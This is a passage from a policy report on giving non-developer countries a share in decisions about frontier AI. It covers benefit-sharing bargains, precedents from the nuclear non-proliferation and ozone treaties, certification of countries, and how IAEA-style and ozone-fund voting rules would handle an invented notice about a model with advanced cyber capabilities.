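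Smaller institutes could make the stronger ones easier to trust by checking a sample of their work. Suppose a lead institute got one result in ten wrong. If a Kenyan team repeated 20 of the institute's tests, chosen at random, it would have about an 88 percent chance of catching at least one error (1 − 0.9^20). Four people could run that many tests, but the team would have to choose them itself and have access to the same version of the model.

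## Proposals for a formal share in decisions

If a Kenyan team found an error in a British test of an American model, it could publish its finding, but the company and the US government would still decide whether to delay the model. Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to give other countries a formal share in such decisions. Developer states could share models, chips or money with countries that keep safety commitments. Governments could trade AI only with countries whose regulation meets a common standard. They could also create an international body that meets, and perhaps votes, when a model becomes dangerous enough.

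### Benefits in return for commitments

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. Developer states and companies could share the resources that go into AI, access to finished models, or the money AI earns. The promises in the table only illustrate what a recipient might owe.

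| What they share | Examples | What the recipient might promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing time, data, training for engineers | To let the provider check that nobody uses the chips to train a dangerous model | Chips are of little use without engineers and data |
| Access | Subsidized or cheaper use of models | To investigate misuse and report incidents | The provider can withdraw access |
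| Money | A share of company profits or tax revenue | To pay for a regulator and adopt agreed safety rules | Rich countries often fall short of their aid targets |

Access can be expensive for poor countries even when nobody restricts it. Around the start of 2025, a programmer's moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month. That was roughly 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. But prices were falling fast, and Dennis and colleagues accept that ordinary competition might spread much of the benefit without any special program.

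They find three motives for benefit sharing, and each would favor different recipients. If the aim is economic growth in poor countries, Malawi should come before the United Arab Emirates. If the aim is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop and regulate technology to suit its own needs, computing time and trained engineers are more useful than cheap subscriptions. The third motive is geopolitical, and it is the only one where the developer state wants something in return. That state might share AI to win customers and allies, or to persuade other countries to follow safety standards and stay out of a dangerous race.

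An exchange of benefits for safety works best when the recipient has something to contribute. The UAE could promise not to host training runs by developers that skip safety tests. Malawi hosts no such runs, so the same promise from it would be worth much less to Washington, and a program run purely as a bargain would give it few benefits.

Kenya might, for example, pass a law requiring data centers to report very large training runs and companies to report AI incidents within 72 hours. Once independent inspectors confirmed that the law was working, Kenya would receive a year of computing time. The two sides would renew the arrangement every year if both had met their commitments. The contract would not give Kenya a vote, so it could influence an American developer's decisions only through the terms it negotiated, such as advance notice of dangerous models.

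Developer states already see reasons to share AI, though not necessarily in return for safety. Trump administration officials have stressed that getting American AI into foreign markets helps counter rivals' influence. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 lists shared benefits as a basic principle. But the sums have often been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export credit bank approved less than $8 million to help other countries buy American AI. Dennis and colleagues expect resistance to sharing to be strongest when AI matters most strategically, which is also when other countries would most want a share.

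In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. As Xinhua describes the proposal, recipients would not have to make safety commitments in return, so it is closer to development aid than to a bargain.

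### How well the nuclear bargain worked

The best-known bargain of this kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they got recognition of their right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of help in obtaining it. The five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) also had to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

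The countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their promise not to build them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the treaty, and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory. But there were serious violations. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programs while they belonged to the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty was also not the only reason for restraint, since countries such as West Germany and Japan relied on American protection and had less need for a bomb.

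Civilian nuclear technology was shared unevenly. The IAEA has helped poorer members use radiation in medicine and farming, and several countries bought reactors. But suppliers restricted the technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, because both can produce material for bombs. In 2008 the main suppliers agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which had built nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Countries that had given up weapons partly to get this trade had reason to question what they had gained.

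The promise of disarmament was the biggest disappointment. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made agreements with each other. China is now adding warheads, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

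The results probably depended largely on how specific the duties were. IAEA inspectors could check whether Sweden was diverting uranium, but the promise to disarm had no deadline, measure of progress or inspector. An AI bargain that gave Kenya detailed duties and Washington only a vague duty to provide "broad access" could easily produce similar results.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, linked the duties of richer and poorer countries more closely. Poorer countries got extra time to phase out the chemicals, and a fund agreed in 1990 paid their additional costs. A country that could not comply because the promised money or technology had not arrived could report this. Nobody could then start a noncompliance case against it until the treaty's members had considered the problem. Kenya could ask for a stronger clause that would let it suspend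 its duties until the promised computing time arrived.

Rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for ozone protection. China and India stayed out of the original agreement, and their growing production of refrigerators could have undone much of what other countries achieved. Both joined after the fund was created. Few implementing countries could undo American or Chinese safety efforts in the same way, though countries able to host large training runs might.

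### Does sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

Nuclear history also supports the main objection to benefit sharing. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. Computing power is at least as flexible as a reactor, since the same chips can process hospital scans or train a model to attack computer networks.

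The danger depends heavily on what a country receives and how. Sharing the weights of a model that helps with biological weapons would be hard to defend, since nobody could recall them. Access through the developer's servers is safer, because the company can limit how customers modify the model, watch for misuse and cut off abusers. For shared computing power, Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Controls built into the chips might provide stronger guarantees, but they need much more research. Money for internet connections, or for a narrow tool that detects crop disease, adds hardly any risk.

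Sharing advanced technology can also intensify competition if the country that receives it decides it can catch up and starts cutting corners to do so. A credible promise to share profits would have the opposite effect, because a country that gains from another's success has less reason to take risks to win.

These safeguards address much of the objection, but a provider that can stop misuse can also stop legitimate use, as foreign customers of Fable 5 discovered in June. Regional chip pools could be a reasonable compromise. If the chips were in Nairobi and staff from several countries checked the workloads, no single foreign government could switch the pool off. But the United States could still refuse to export replacements when the chips became outdated.

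### Certifying countries

Under a benefit-sharing contract, the developer state still writes most of the rules for its own companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would give other countries a part in writing them. It would certify countries, not companies, in these steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards, with advice from companies and independent experts.
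2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. In one version, a developer needs a license for any frontier model trained with more than about 10^24 operations. AI firms that use a lot of computing power and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips also need licenses.
3. The organization checks whether the country has adopted the standards and can enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
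5. They may also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
6. In a stricter version, a country must enforce these trade bans to keep its own certificate.

The numbers are examples from 2023 and already look outdated. The limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the EU's current threshold and a hundredth of California's, so it would now cover many models far from the frontier.

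The stricter version addresses a common weakness of international agreements, where each country would rather let others bear the cost of punishing a violator. A country that could lose its own certificate for trading with a violator would have a strong reason to join in the punishment. But if one major market left the agreement, others could follow. Trager and colleagues expect that the agreement would then fall back to the weaker version, if it survived at all.

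Air travel already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee aviation, and other governments decide whether to act. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico no longer met ICAO standards, and it stopped Mexican airlines from adding services to the United States until September 2023. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the fall, so the figures are weak evidence for certification.

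An implementing country would get a share of the seats on the organization's board, help set the standards and have some assurance about the AI it imports. If it could not afford its own regulator, it could ask the organization to monitor its companies. In return, it would have to pass and enforce the law and give up some trade. A Kenyan start-up, for example, might have to stop using a cheap model because the developer's home country had no certificate.

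Each country's regulators would inspect its own developers, so an American company's secrets would stay with American officials. This makes the proposal easier for a developer state to accept, as does some assurance that its rival's companies would have to meet the same standards. But the reason for a standard may itself be secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization could then consider a government's recommended standard without the technical explanation. In that case, Kenya would vote on a standard that it couldn't evaluate.

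### If a developer state stays out

Certification would work best against a small country that tried to attract careless developers. A company that moved to Paraguay to avoid the rules would lose its supply of chips and most of its customers.

The United States would be much harder to pressure. It has no general licensing system for frontier models, so it would currently fail the test. Members would then have to refuse American models and products made with them. That could include a German car whose engineers had used Claude, although customs officers couldn't detect this by inspecting the car. The export ban would require South Korea to withhold memory chips from its most important ally. Few governments would do this, and American tariffs would probably deter many of those willing to try.

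Members could ban only direct sales of frontier models, and not cars. This narrower ban would be easier to enforce, but it would do little more than a coalition that admits only tested models, and it would likewise require members to account for a large share of the developer's sales.

If the United States joined and China stayed out, the bans would have more force, since the United States already restricts chip exports to China. But China could reasonably see certification as the same restrictions with international approval. The World Internet Conference report, which is not an official Chinese position, criticizes export controls and "technological blockades" and argues that this zero-sum approach makes countries less willing to cooperate on AI safety. Many implementing countries would also lose the Chinese open-weight models they rely on.

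The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for the trade bans. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every UN member eventually joined. But the United States and the main European producers belonged from the start, so the bans put pressure on countries that needed those markets. This suggests certification could sustain an agreement once both developer states had joined, but probably couldn't make the United States join.

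A powerful country may also get gentler treatment after it joins. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes banks wary of them. The threat of being listed seems to work on most governments. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. But the FATF didn't list the United States when it rated the country noncompliant in 2016 on identifying the real owners of companies.

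### An institution that meets when a model crosses a threshold

The Call for Control asked UN members to explore an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, but it did not specify what those states could do. They might be able to demand tests and delay a release, or only to exchange views.

In the stronger version, an implementing country would be notified when a model crossed a threshold, see some of the evidence, and vote on what to do. In return, it would help pay for inspectors, keep what it learned secret, and accept decisions it had opposed.

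A developer state would lose some control over its own companies, but it would get the same notices about its rival's models. If Alibaba trained a model that could break into American banks, the United States would want to know before the release. It might still refuse the arrangement, hoping to learn this from its own spies while keeping the abilities of American models to itself.

### Two ways to divide the votes

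The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats. The outgoing board gives ten of them to the countries it judges most advanced in atomic technology and, in practice, three more to the most advanced countries in regions that have none of the ten. The full membership elects the other 22. Each country on the board has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions, so the most advanced countries can count on a seat but have no veto. In 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

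Applied to AI, this rule would mostly favor rich middle powers over countries like Malawi. There are only two developer states, so the other eight seats for the most advanced countries would go to places such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. The two developer states would have one vote each.

The committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's fund has 14 members, seven from donor countries and seven from recipient countries. It tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes overall and a majority in each group, so neither group can outvote the other and no single country has a veto.

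For AI, the effect would depend on how the treaty divided the countries. If the only members of a group were the two developer states, the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If the group contained the seven countries with the most advanced AI, any four would be a majority, and five of the seven would be implementing countries.

### One notice under both rules

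In this invented example, an American company notifies the institution that its new model has crossed an agreed cyber threshold. The model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and exploit them without human help. The company plans to release it in 30 days.

Kenya asks for tests on mobile payment systems. Germany wants a delay of 60 days. Brazil wants the company to send every member full details of the flaws the model has found, so that their cyber agencies can protect their systems. The United States opposes the delay and the full disclosure. Singapore proposes a warning with repair instructions but no details that would help an attacker. Under the ozone rule, the "advanced group" is the seven countries with the most advanced AI.

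| Request | IAEA rule, 35 seats | Result | Ozone rule, 14 seats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on payment systems | 27 to 5 | Passes | Advanced group 5 to 2, others 7 to 0 | Passes |
| Delay of 60 days | 20 to 13 | Passes | Advanced group 3 to 4, others 7 to 0 | Fails |
| Full details of the flaws | 18 to 15 | Passes | Advanced group 2 to 5, others 6 to 1 | Fails |
| Warning with repair instructions | 31 to 1 | Passes | Advanced group 6 to 1, others 7 to 0 | Passes |

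Under the ozone rule, the delay wins 10 of the 14 votes, more than two-thirds, but fails because four of the seven advanced countries oppose it. Under the IAEA rule, the same request passes with 20 of the 33 votes cast, despite American opposition. A treaty could instead require a two-thirds majority for a delay, as the IAEA does for its budget. The request would then need 22 votes and would fail.

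The IAEA rule therefore makes it easier for implementing countries to act, while the ozone rule helps the less advanced ones block action. If the advanced countries proposed that only they should receive future notices, four votes from the other group could block the proposal under the ozone rule. Under the IAEA rule, with a 35-seat board, the 13 members chosen for their technology would need only five more votes to pass it.

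The power to block a decision is most useful to those who prefer the default outcome. If a company may release a model unless the board delays it, the advanced group can protect the release by voting against a delay, whereas if the company needs the board's approval, the other group can hold the model back. A developer state would probably care more about this default than about the number of seats. It could also fairly argue against requiring approval, because a deadlocked board could keep a useful defensive tool from hospitals and power companies for months.

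A vote wouldn't settle the matter if the United States defied it, because only the US government could make an American company wait. When a country breaks the IAEA's inspection rules, the board can report it to the Security Council, but the United States could veto penalties against itself there. Other members could only keep the model out of their own markets, so the notice would be more useful to them than the vote. Even if Kenya lost every vote, its cyber agency would have 30 days to strengthen its defenses.

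### What governments, the UN and companies have asked for

The United States still rejects international authority over its AI companies. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes President Trump's September accord with those companies as mainly self-regulation. Sharing American AI with friendly countries fits this policy much better than certification or an international vote, as long as Washington sets the terms.

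China favors a central role for the UN, but it doesn't appear to have said publicly that it would let other countries delay a Chinese model. On either board described above, China could be outvoted as easily as the United States.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had welcomed the Call for Control, Hindustan Times reports. At the Bridgetown summit on November 23, he went further and asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026), but he did not specify how they would vote or what they could block.

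The call he announced from Bridgetown was more cautious, asking member states to "begin discussions" on the framework, according to dpa-AFX. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, placed more emphasis on national power. She said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power in AI, and that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

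Leading developers have asked for some of what such an institution would need. At the Security Council in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing threats with governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess frontier models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) does not report either of them asking for foreign governments to have a vote on a model's release.

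Other companies are less interested in restraint. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want development to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in Bridgetown that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI services, so wider access would help its business as well as poorer countries.

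Governments do not appear to have started negotiating a treaty on any of these designs by early December, although the countries behind the Call for Control had asked experts to look at possible mechanisms. Negotiations would most likely start with incident reporting, which both Altman and Guterres support. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council that countries also need a common definition of an AI incident. An agreed definition would settle which failures companies should report to Kenya or Barbados, though it would not give either country a vote.
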